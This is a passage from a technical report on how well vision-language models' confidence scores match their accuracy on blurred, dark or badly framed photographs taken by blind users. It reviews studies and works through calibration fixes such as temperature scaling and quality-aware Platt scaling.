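The new model is less confident every time, including on the pill bottle, which both models described correctly. In the separate example of the bottle of seasoning, AoANet was wrong with 62% confidence, while the new model correctly wrote "pills" with 35% confidence. A user who doubted any caption under 50% would have believed AoANet's wrong caption and distrusted the new model's correct one.

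There is slight evidence that the new model also ranks captions better. AoANet gave the green tea caption the highest confidence of the four, so no threshold could block it and keep the correct caption of the pill bottle. With the new model, a threshold of 0.33 would block the soda caption and keep the pill bottle one. But the researchers selected these four examples. Yu and colleagues suggest withholding captions below a threshold, but they do not report AUROC, the relevant test for that use. A low ECE does not show that a model ranks captions well, as the results Ferdous reports for a small VLM showed.

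The similar ECE on easy and medium photographs has two possible explanations. Confidence may have fallen mainly on hard photographs, which would be an improvement because the score would help separate them from easy ones. Alternatively, confidence may have fallen on all photographs, turning moderate overconfidence on easy ones into equally large underconfidence. ECE would stay the same in that case because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. Confidence fell by 0.12 and 0.17 on the two easy examples, which suggests the second explanation, but confirming it would require the average confidence and accuracy at each difficulty level.

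The size of the test is also unclear. Yu and colleagues say they sorted the validation split into 4,918 easy, 9,773 medium and 1,406 hard images, a total of 16,097, but the official validation split has only 7,750. Medium images also make up 61% of their total, compared with 22.6% of the whole dataset. If the validation split resembles the whole dataset, it contains about 5,300 easy, 1,750 medium and 520 hard photographs. The counts may be a reporting error that doesn't affect the ECE, but readers can't tell how many hard photographs were used to calculate the 44%, and Yu and colleagues give no confidence interval for it.

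Hard photographs also have fewer references, which lowers the accuracy measured on them, so a model can lower its ECE on these photographs by fitting its confidence to flawed labels. The scores that Gurari and colleagues report for AoANet suggest that this effect is large. From easy to hard images, BLEU-1 fell by 48%, from 69.8 to 36.0, and CIDEr fell by 31%, from 64.3 to 44.3. BLEU-1 accepts a word that appears in any reference, so having fewer references directly lowers the score, while CIDEr averages over the references.

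The study shows that training with distorted copies and a consistency term can lower word-level ECE on hard photographs, but not that the new model is better at identifying its own mistakes. Rescaling AoANet's scores could probably achieve much of the same reduction in ECE and would have been a useful baseline.

### Are the images that people refuse hard for a model?

Annotator refusal measures whether sighted people can recognise something in a photograph. The table below compares Chiu and colleagues' refusal rates with the accuracy of four VLMs that Garg and colleagues tested on product photographs, to see how well refusal predicts a model's errors. The first column gives the percentage of photographs with each flaw which at least two of five workers refused. The figures for blur and framing follow from Chiu and colleagues' other percentages by Bayes' rule (for blur, 71.0% × 14.8% ÷ 41.0%).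 The remaining columns give the percentage of products that each model identified correctly.

| Flaw | Refused by people | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation | 8% | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing | 19% | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur | 26% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

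The columns are not strictly comparable, because photographs in the first column may have other flaws, while those in the model columns have only the one named. Even so, the flaws rank in the same order of difficulty for GPT-4.1 and Llama as for people. Rotation is the most difficult flaw for Molmo but the least difficult for people, probably because people can tilt their heads or use the rotate button that the workers had. Only 55 photographs had rotation as their sole flaw, but Molmo's drop is too large to be chance.

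A photograph can also be easy for people and hard for every model. Garg and colleagues kept only photographs that at least three of the five workers had captioned, so their set contains no hard images by the definition above. GPT-4.1 failed on a quarter of the flawed photographs. On those that combined blur, bad framing and rotation, GPT-4.1 failed on 36% and Molmo on 84%.

Part of the gap comes from the task, because a worker could write "a can of food", whereas Garg and colleagues required the product, brand and variety. But a person could find this information for every photograph they kept, since the researchers identified each product themselves, sometimes with an online search, and dropped the photographs where they could not. They also judged all 7,436 captions by hand, because the crowdworkers' captions were inconsistent about what the products were.

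Refusal is thus a reasonable first way to sort photographs, but a photograph with few refusals can still be hard for a particular model. In its test on photographs of dishes, *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses each model's own results, labeling an image as one to abstain on if the model does not rank the right dish first and also fails in ten separate attempts. This catches a weakness like Molmo's with rotation, but it gives every model its own set of hard images, so comparing two models at "the hard level" would mean comparing them on different photographs. A team can avoid this by using refusals and flaws to define the groups and the model's own errors only to measure accuracy within them.

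Refusals can also serve as training data for a separate warning. Chiu and colleagues trained a network to predict from the photograph alone whether at least two workers would refuse it. Its F1 score was 0.71, against 0.16 for random guessing. Five existing measures of image quality could not separate recognisable photographs from unrecognisable ones, perhaps in part because their developers had relied on artificial distortions. Such a warning would help with dark or blocked photographs, of which workers refused just over 40%, but it would do little for a model that fails on photographs people find easy.

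### Current models and unanswerable questions

Recognising the object in a photograph is often not enough to answer a blind user's question about it. According to Chiu and colleagues, 28.7% of the questions that blind users asked about their photographs are unanswerable, rising to 58.7% when the photograph is unrecognisable. But about 70% of the unanswerable questions come with recognisable photographs. A typical case would be a clear picture of a medicine bottle with the dose on the side facing away. All five workers could caption it, so it would count as easy, but any dose the model gives would be a guess. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packaging were legible.

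Unanswerable questions provide a simple test of calibration. If 28.7% of the questions in a set are unanswerable, a system that always gives a substantive answer can be right at most 71.3% of the time, so average confidence above that is too high. *Lost in Contrast* uses the official VizWiz labels for this test and counts abstention as correct when the photograph lacks the information.

Accuracy on VizWiz questions remains low for many open models. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested nine of them on a multilingual version, and accuracy in widely used languages ranged from 19.5% for PaliGemma to 44.8% for Qwen2-VL. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures indicate how difficult the questions are, not the best current performance.

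*SIEVES* (2026) addresses confidence more directly by measuring what share of VizWiz questions a system can answer while keeping errors among its answers below a limit. Pixel-Reasoner, the model in the results below, got about half of all the questions right. "Trained selector" is a separate model trained to judge whether an answer is correct, and SIEVES is a selector that also scores the visual evidence for the answer.

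| Highest error rate allowed | Token probability | Stated confidence | Trained selector | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0% | 27.1% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 0% | 44.8% | 41.1% |

No threshold on stated confidence brought the error rate down to 30%. With token probability, keeping errors to 10% required withholding almost 99% of the answers. Training a selector helped considerably at looser error limits, but at 1%, a limit someone might want for medicines, none of the methods produced a usable system. Some answers counted as errors may be good answers worded differently from the crowdworkers', which would make the strict limits harder to reach than they should be.

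The VLMs of 2025 are still less accurate on flawed photographs than on good ones, and the *SIEVES* results show that confidence scores rank answers poorly on this kind of photograph. Neither result shows whether ECE still rises with difficulty. Garg and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, and *SIEVES* measures how well scores select answers, not whether they match the observed accuracy. No one appears to have repeated the comparison by Yu and colleagues with a current VLM.

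A team could easily run this test on the official validation split, which should contain about 520 hard photographs, plus about 170 that all five workers refused to caption. People could label the claims in a VLM's captions of these photographs and of an equal number of easy ones. The team could then report average confidence, accuracy and AUROC for each difficulty level and image flaw. For the photographs that all the workers refused, it could report how often the model names an object and with what confidence. VizWiz-Captions has been public since 2020, so a current VLM may have trained on it, and the team should repeat the test on new photographs from its own users.

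## Testing on deliberately degraded images

Blind people's photographs often have several flaws at once, and a blurred photograph may also show a less familiar object than a sharp one. If a model is overconfident on such photographs, testers can't easily tell which feature is responsible. They can find out by degrading clear images by known amounts:

1. Run the model on clear images with known correct answers.
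2. Apply one degradation, such as blur, to all the images at several strengths, and run the model on each version.
3. Compute accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC at each strength and plot them against it.
4. Run the model on a blank image to find its accuracy and confidence with no visual evidence.

The images and questions are the same at every strength, so any consistent change comes from the degradation.

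If blur lowers accuracy from 95% to 50% and mean confidence stays at 0.95, the ECE is at least 0.45. The AUROC may still be high, in which case a higher confidence threshold would remove most of the errors.

### Choosing the range of strengths

Many tests follow ImageNet-C, a collection of image corruptions with five severity levels. The levels have no physical unit, so nothing guarantees that level 5 is severe enough to make a model fail. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, graded fog by visibility instead, meaning the distance at which a black object almost vanishes. In their fog model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

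t = exp(−3.912 × distance ÷ visibility),

and the fog supplies the rest of the brightness. For an object 13.8 metres away, a typical depth in their images, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres and only 3% when it is 15.6 metres.

One study tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters on up to 1,000 MSCOCO photographs. The models had to identify the object inside a red box from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 99% of the clear images and 97% at a visibility of 62.5 metres. Its accuracy fell to 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres, which is no better than guessing.

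The five ImageNet-C fog levels corresponded to visibilities between 110 and 55 metres, and at these levels all five models stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clear images. The models start to fail only in thicker fog, so a team that tested only the standard levels would conclude that fog was nearly harmless. The distances are approximate because they depend on another model's depth estimates.

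### Stated confidence in early commercial models

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, April 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test had 36 everyday questions, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 that required counting. The researchers added noise, blur or JPEG compression to each image at five levels, asked the models to state their confidence, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

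One question asked what was on a sheep. GPT-4 Vision correctly answered that there was a tag on the sheep's ear, with 95% confidence. After the researchers added level 2 noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

On the everyday questions, mean confidence was higher than accuracy for every model at every level. As the images got worse, accuracy fell somewhat while confidence changed little. ECE therefore rose, clearly under noise but only slightly under blur and compression. On the tricky questions, ECE rose clearly under all three.

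The size of the increase is uncertain because small samples can inflate ECE, especially as accuracy approaches 50%. That there was an increase is more convincing, since all three models showed one under all three corruptions.

The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly degraded images, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left those cases out of both accuracy and ECE. This can lower ECE even if the confidence scores don't change. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 30 images and is right on 12. Its accuracy is 40%, so it is overconfident by 50 points. If it refuses to answer 10 of the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the other 20 is 60% and the gap shrinks to 30 points.

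Users still benefit, because they get 10 fewer wrong answers. On the tricky questions, GPT-4 Vision refused far more often than the other two models and had the lowest ECE. Refusals don't explain all of its advantage, because under noise the three models refused everyday questions at similar rates but had different ECEs. Borszukovszki and colleagues also found that the models recognised heavy blur as a problem more often than noise, which they sometimes mistook for the dots of a pointillist painting.

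### Where token probability stops helping

The test could not compare token probabilities with stated confidence because commercial services did not provide the probabilities for those models. Ferdous made that comparison in July 2026 with two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. Each model identified dishes in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Ferdous tested each photograph clean and with six types of degradation at three strengths each, for a total of 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

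SmolVLM almost never wrote a confidence in the required format. For Qwen2-VL, the results include:

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Lowest resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium darkness | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
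| Severe darkness | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The clean row depends on a single wrong answer. The next four rows have 7 to 13 errors each, so they are better evidence. In all four, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. Among these four conditions, the 95% intervals for the two AUROCs overlap only for glare.

The severe darkness condition reduced brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing would achieve, while mean stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and mean token probability by 0.057. The ECE was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability. A correction fitted on clean images further increased the ECE of stated confidence. Token probability also lost its advantage in ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.62 and an interval from 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance.

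SmolVLM's accuracy dropped from 0.97 to 0.42 in the same condition, and the AUROC of its token probability was 0.54. Neither model's confidence was therefore useful for identifying its errors. However, the test covers only one food dataset, with about 100 images per condition and only multiple-choice questions.

Fauzan and Surya found the same pattern with newer models, more images and a different degradation. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of token probability was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. At 15.6 metres, a quarter of the answers were wrong, but many of these errors could still be identified from their token probability.

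A confidence threshold chosen on clear images would let too many errors through on degraded ones. Fauzan and Surya pooled all the images with a visibility of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and in simulated underwater light. On these images, only 45% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with a token probability of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Compressed models

Small models and compressed versions of larger ones can run on a phone, which makes them attractive for assistive apps. In a follow-up test on degraded images, Ferdous compressed the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.888, but the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A 7-billion-parameter version, also at 4 bits, reached 0.98. A team should therefore measure confidence on the exact version it will release, since checking accuracy alone could miss such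 a drop.

In March 2026, Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, an uncompressed model with half a billion parameters. Each answered 2,000 questions and captioned 2,000 MSCOCO images. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On clean images the results were:

| Model | Questions: accuracy | Questions: ECE | Captions: accuracy | Captions: ECE |
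|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 55.6% | 0.443 | 91.0% | 0.087 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 47.8% | 0.228 | 92.2% | 0.431 |

Qwen's confidence was about 0.999 on the questions and 0.998 on the captions, with every output in the top bin. Its ECE is therefore almost equal to the share of its outputs labelled wrong. Such high confidence is surprising for captions, which usually have many good wordings. A team that sees it should check that it recorded the probabilities before sampling settings sharpened them.

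The caption results also depend on a lenient label. A caption counted as correct if it shared one content word of at least three letters with the reference, so the twenty-dollar caption of the one-dollar bill would pass. If a stricter label marked 60% of each model's captions correct, Qwen's ECE would be about 0.40. SmolVLM2's mean confidence on captions was 0.49, so its ECE could be as low as 0.11. The smaller model might then look better calibrated than Qwen. Erol acknowledges that the label is coarse and that the nearly equal accuracies do not show that the captions are equally good.

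Erol's blur test applied one mild level of blur to 100 images that both models had got right. Both models fell from 100% to 97% accuracy. An uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97% on the same images with and without blur, but a difference of three images is too small to show that compression made the model more sensitive to blur. Erol reports only accuracy for this test, so the results do not show whether blur changed either model's calibration.

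### Changes that accuracy hides

A test that starts only with images the model gets right also cannot detect cases where degradation turns a wrong answer into a right one. In Fauzan and Surya's experiment, SmolVLM2-2.2B was right on 85% of the clear images and 89% of the images at the mildest ImageNet-C fog level.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called BENCH-C to study such changes. They selected 849 of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, favouring those whose answers varied most when the images were degraded. They then applied 19 corruptions at five levels and tested 13 VLMs, converting each model's scores for the options into probabilities.

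Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) compares the probabilities for the same question before and after degradation. It has two ingredients:

- *C*, the mismatch between confidence and correctness, is 1 minus the top option's probability if that option is right, and the top option's probability if it is wrong.
- *S* is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

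If ΔC and ΔS are the changes caused by degradation, then

RAS = −ΔC − max(ΔC, 0) × max(−ΔS, 0) − max(−ΔC, 0) × max(ΔS, 0).

The first term is negative when the mismatch grows. The second adds a penalty if the probabilities also become more concentrated, and the third reduces the credit for an improvement if they become more spread out. For example, if a wrong answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and *S* falls from 0.84 to 0.31, the RAS is −0.40 − 0.40 × 0.53 = −0.61. Accuracy doesn't change, because the answer was wrong both times.

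An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while the mismatch grows. A model answers 100 questions about clear images. It gets 60 right with a confidence of 0.90 and 40 wrong with a confidence of 0.60, so the average mismatch is 0.30. Mild blur then changes its answers as follows:

| Answers | Before blur | After blur |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | right, 0.90 | right, 0.75 |
| 1 | right, 0.90 | wrong, 0.60 |
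| 3 | wrong, 0.60 | right, 0.50 |
| 37 | wrong, 0.60 | wrong, 0.60 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, but the average mismatch rises to 0.39, mostly because the model becomes less confident in answers that are still right.

Across all models and conditions in BENCH-C, the changes were:

| Clean image → degraded image | Share of cases | Average RAS |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
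| right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

Accuracy rarely rose, and all 13 models lost accuracy on average, by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images but also the largest loss and the lowest RAS. The wrong answers that became correct are weak evidence of better perception, since unstable answers are sometimes correct by chance. Sui and colleagues deliberately chose unstable questions, so the percentages do not measure how often such changes happen in ordinary use.

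A negative RAS does not prove that calibration got worse either. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and has a confidence of 0.90 on all of them. If degradation lowers every confidence to 0.60 without changing the answers, the model becomes perfectly calibrated and its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0. But the average mismatch rises from 0.42 to 0.48, so the RAS is negative. Sui and colleagues say that *C* describes single answers and is not an estimate of calibration. RAS is useful for finding which answers lost support, and a team should report it alongside ECE.

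BENCH-C can also test models that return only text, by estimating the probabilities from repeated samples. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, sampling gave an RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from the actual probabilities. GPT-4o, tested with the sampling method on 100 questions, lost 7.6 points of accuracy and had an RAS of −0.106.

### Why confidence stays high without visual evidence

When the image contains no useful information, a VLM's token probabilities depend on the question, the words generated so far and what usually followed similar text in training. For "What colour is the stop sign?", a probability of 0.99 for "red" is reasonable even without a photograph. When the question is about the dose on a medicine box, a common dose can also get a high probability, although nothing in the image supports it.

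*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes this as the model filling in the missing image from the question. It argues mathematically that, among models that ignore images, the one with the lowest training loss gives each answer its probability given the question alone. If many training questions can be answered from their text, that model's loss is already close to the minimum, so further training does little to make it use the image. For 46.1% of the questions in ten question sets, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. That figure includes lucky guesses, because only one of the five had to be right.

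Typical answers explain why a model still has a favourite, but not why its confidence is so high. Fauzan and Surya chose the wrong options so that always picking the most common type of object would be right only 29% of the time. A calibrated guesser would therefore have a confidence of about 0.25 to 0.29. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, the models had these averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Token probability, blank image | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell" when offered |
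|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | not available | 100% |

Token probability was almost the same in thick fog as with a blank grey image, so the fogged photographs contributed almost nothing to it. Four of the five models were far more confident than the accuracy of their guesses justified. SmolVLM2 was not, but its confidence was also too low on images it could read. Asking for a low confidence score when the image was unclear didn't help. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's mean stated confidence in the thickest fog was 0.96.

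The last column shows that the models could respond to the missing evidence when "I cannot tell" was an option. Confidence without that option may be high partly because Fauzan and Surya count only the probability on the four named objects. Suppose a model gives "I cannot tell" a probability of 0.95, "car" 0.04 and the other three objects 0.01 in total. Counting only the four objects, the confidence in "car" is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.80. Adding the option does not fully solve the problem, because SmolVLM2 also chose it for 96% of the clear images.

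### Hard questions about clear images

Degrading an image removes evidence, but a question can also be hard when all the evidence is there, such as how many birds are in a sharp photograph of 260. A model may handle uncertainty well in one situation and badly in the other, so results from one may not apply to the other.

Borszukovszki and colleagues asked models for 95% confidence intervals on counting questions. In most conditions, including those with undamaged images, the interval contained the true number less than a quarter of the time. Stronger degradation made no consistent difference, so this overconfidence came from the task. But on their tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew as the images got worse.

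To separate the two effects, a tester can ask easy and hard questions about both clear and degraded images. In this invented example, the numbers are percentage points of overconfidence:

| | Clear image | Degraded image | Added by degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Hard question | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Someone who tested only hard questions on degraded images might attribute all 50 points to the blur, when 40 of them were present before it. BENCH-C's selection favours questions whose answers change as the image degrades, so it is not a test of hard questions in this sense. A question that every model gets wrong in the same way at every level counts as insensitive to degradation, however hard it is.

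The two problems also need different remedies. A blind user can retake a blurred photograph. If the model cannot count the birds in a sharp photograph, a stronger model or a person might help, but another sharp photograph will not. A single confidence score does not show which remedy to try, so a system would also need an estimate of image quality.

### From questions to captions

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, so their numbers do not transfer to captions. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a guess at a serial number in a caption is almost never right. However, the models' tendency to fall back on likely text should affect captions too.

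The most direct evidence about free descriptions comes from removing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. Across 20 categories, the models on average described visual details and expressed no doubt in more than 60% of cases. Instructions typical of model evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The invented details included licence plates and expiration dates, so a blind user whose photograph of a food packet failed to upload could receive an invented date.

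*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates for 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples. The models answered confidently without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. Larger and newer models therefore have this problem too, but a missing image is an extreme case, and a model may react differently to a very dark image. Asadi and colleagues judged whether the wording expressed doubt but did not record a numerical confidence, so their rates cannot be converted into an ECE.

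*HorusEye* (2026) proposes a score for descriptions of degraded emergency images. The score adds 1 for each invented detail and 0.5 times a measure of overconfident wording, then subtracts 0.3 times a measure of hedging, such as "appears to be". If hedging is measured by counting phrases, a description with one invented detail, four hedges and no overconfident wording scores 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, and *HorusEye* interprets negative scores as appropriate uncertainty. Hedges about the background would thus cancel out the penalty for inventing an exit. Labeling each claim and checking whether the hedges apply to the wrong ones is safer.

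The claims in a model's captions may also change as the image gets worse, and a test can handle this in two ways. One is to generate a new caption for every version of the image and label its claims. This measures the calibration that users would experience, but the claims differ between versions. The other is to keep the claims from the clear image and compute the probability of "Yes" for each one with every degraded version. This shows whether confidence falls as the evidence disappears. In both cases, people should label the claims using the clear image, because degrading an image does not change what was in the scene.

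Captions can also become vaguer as images are degraded. If a model writes "a box of aspirin, 100 mg" for a clear photograph and "a container" for a dark version of it, the share of correct claims may stay high while the caption loses the information the user wanted. Evaluators could detect this by counting the names and numbers in the captions at each degradation strength.

The probability of "Yes" should be checked separately, because a model may have a default reply. Fauzan and Surya asked models whether the object in the box was, say, a car. In the thickest fog, three models answered "No" almost every time, with mean confidences between 0.92 and 1.00. This default is fairly safe for checking captions, since the system would withhold false claims, though it would withhold true ones too. Erol found the opposite tendency in SmolVLM2-500M, which answered "Yes" in at least 98% of cases when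 asked whether it was true that an object in the picture was not shown, perhaps because it ignored the "not". Asking the same questions with a blank image shows a particular model's default answer.

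## Correcting miscalibrated confidence

A team that finds its system's confidence too high or too low can adjust the scores with a formula or change how the model produces them. Using a formula takes much less work. It works well when the photographs the system is used on resemble those in the calibration set, but it can make calibration worse when they don't.

### Converting the scores

Most conversions start from log-odds. A confidence *c* has log-odds z = log(c ÷ (1 − c)), which is 0 for a confidence of 0.5 and 2.2 for 0.9. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) turns log-odds back into a confidence. The standard methods are:

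- **Temperature scaling** computes σ(z ÷ T). A temperature *T* above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes it away from 0.5. When a model chooses among several options, the method divides every logit by *T* before the softmax.
- **Platt scaling** computes σ(az + b). The extra number *b* can raise or lower all the scores together.
- **Isotonic regression** has no fixed formula. As Nixon and colleagues explain, it finds the step function *f* that never falls as confidence rises and has the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)².

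To fit one of these to a captioning system, a team would:

1. Label the claims in captions of the calibration images and record each claim's confidence.
2. For temperature or Platt scaling, search for the *T*, or the *a* and *b*, with the lowest log loss on those claims.
3. For isotonic regression, sort the claims by confidence and replace each score with the share of correct claims at that score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share, merge the neighbouring groups. If equal numbers of claims at 0.7 and 0.8 are correct 70% and 60% of the time, both scores become 0.65.
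4. Fix the result and measure calibration on other images.

System C from the first table in this report gave 0.99 to 50 captions, of which 45 were correct, and 0.80 to 50 others, of which 25 were correct. Fitting each method to those 100 captions gives:

| Correction | 0.99 becomes | 0.80 becomes | ECE on the same captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.195 |
| Temperature, T = 2.53 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.087 |
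| Platt, a = 0.68, b = −0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Isotonic | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so confidence ends up too low on one group and too high on the other. It also can't move a confidence across 0.5. The two zeros make the calibration look better than it is, because 50 captions per group measure accuracy only roughly, and new photographs would give somewhat different shares of correct captions.

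Isotonic regression is the most flexible method and the most likely to overfit a small calibration set. If the 30 most confident claims in that set are all correct, it assigns 1.0 to every later claim in that range, although 30 claims in a row would be correct about one time in five even with a true error rate of 5%. Temperature scaling was the simplest method and often the most effective in Guo and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.

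None of these methods can put a wrong claim below a right one if it started above it. They all apply one function that never decreases, so the order of the scores stays the same, apart from ties that isotonic regression creates. Systems B and C have the same AUROC for this reason. (With several options per question, a temperature can reorder different questions slightly, but it never changes which option comes out on top.)

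Better ranking requires new information, such as a second confidence estimate. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a study of medical VLMs, takes one confidence estimate before the model answers and another after, fits a temperature to each, and averages the two in log-odds. After scaling, estimates of 0.90 and 0.60 would combine to 0.79.

### Why classifiers are easier

Temperature scaling has worked well on models that match an image to a list of labels. These models turn the image and each label (written as, for example, "a photo of a dog") into vectors, then apply the softmax to the similarities between the image vector and the label vectors. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 such models, many of them versions of CLIP, in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*.

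The researchers fitted the temperature on ordinary photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar images. After scaling, the average ECE was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A temperature fitted on a dataset with only ten classes also lowered ECE on ImageNet's sketches. About 40 to 50 images were enough to fit the temperature, even with 1,000 possible labels.

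Tu and colleagues calibrated on artificial images, which they made by having a language model describe each class and an image generator draw the descriptions. This lowered the average ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07.

The same may not hold for a captioning system, because a caption's token probabilities, unlike a classifier's label probabilities, depend on the choice of wording and can stay high without visual evidence. The kind of image also matters, since a sketch of a dog still shows a dog, but a very dark photograph may show nothing recognisable. Tu and colleagues leave text-generating models, such as LLaVA, to later work.

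### A temperature that fails in the dark

Ferdous tried temperature scaling on the stated confidence of a small VLM identifying food. The model was underconfident on clean photographs: its stated confidence was about 90%, but it was right 99% of the time. Ferdous found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on a separate set of clean photographs, then applied it unchanged to degraded photographs.

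Dividing by 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which is the same as squaring the odds. A confidence of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. Squaring gives 81 to 1, or 0.988. Applying the same calculation to the average confidence in severe darkness gives:

| | Clean | Severe darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Average confidence before | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| The same confidence after T = 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
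| Reported ECE before | 0.090 | 0.650 |
| Reported ECE after | 0.002 | 0.756 |

The correction almost eliminated calibration error on clean images and on several mild degradations. With light JPEG compression, for instance, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.002. In severe darkness, however, the correction raised confidence that was already far too high.

Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant score cannot add information the score lacks. The model output 90% in almost every case, so no other formula would have worked either, because any function of that number would give clean and dark photographs nearly the same result. Another reason ECE increased is that the model was underconfident on the calibration images but overconfident on the dark ones, so the correction raised its confidence when it should have lowered it.

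The fitted value of *T* is also unreliable when the calibration set contains few errors. At 99% accuracy, a set of 100 photographs contains about one error. If it contained none, the log loss would keep falling as *T* approached 0, and minimizing it would push every confidence toward 1.

### Fitting by image quality

A team could instead fit a separate correction for each level of image quality, or add a measure of quality *q*, such as brightness, to Platt scaling:

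c′ = σ(az + b + dq)

Two claims with the same original confidence can then get different scores, which can improve ranking across a mix of clear and dark photographs. Among equally dark photographs, the correction still doesn't help separate correct claims from wrong ones. If the model is right 22% of the time on dark photographs, the corrected confidence would be about 0.22, which is low enough to justify asking for another photograph.

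This method needs labelled claims from photographs at every quality level, including the worst that users take. It also needs a program that measures quality at run time, when photographs have no quality labels. If that program classifies a dark photograph as clean, the system in the example above would raise its confidence from 0.87 to 0.98 on an answer that is probably wrong.

The quality measures also need testing on real photographs, since the five existing measures that Chiu and colleagues tried failed on VizWiz. No published work seems to have tested separate corrections by image quality for captioning models. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model processes the photograph, rather than relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

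### Asking about the image first

When a service returns only text, a team can try to correct the model's confidence by changing the prompt. Xuan and colleagues first ask the model to describe the image and state its confidence in that description. They then ask it to answer the question and state a new confidence, given its earlier assessment.

They tested this on the picture versions of the questions in IsoBench, which presents each question both as a picture and as text. The comparison included a prompt that asks for several candidate answers with confidences, and "self-reflection", where the model answers first and rates its answer in a second round.

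| Prompt | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 72B: accuracy | 72B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Several candidates | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| Image first | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

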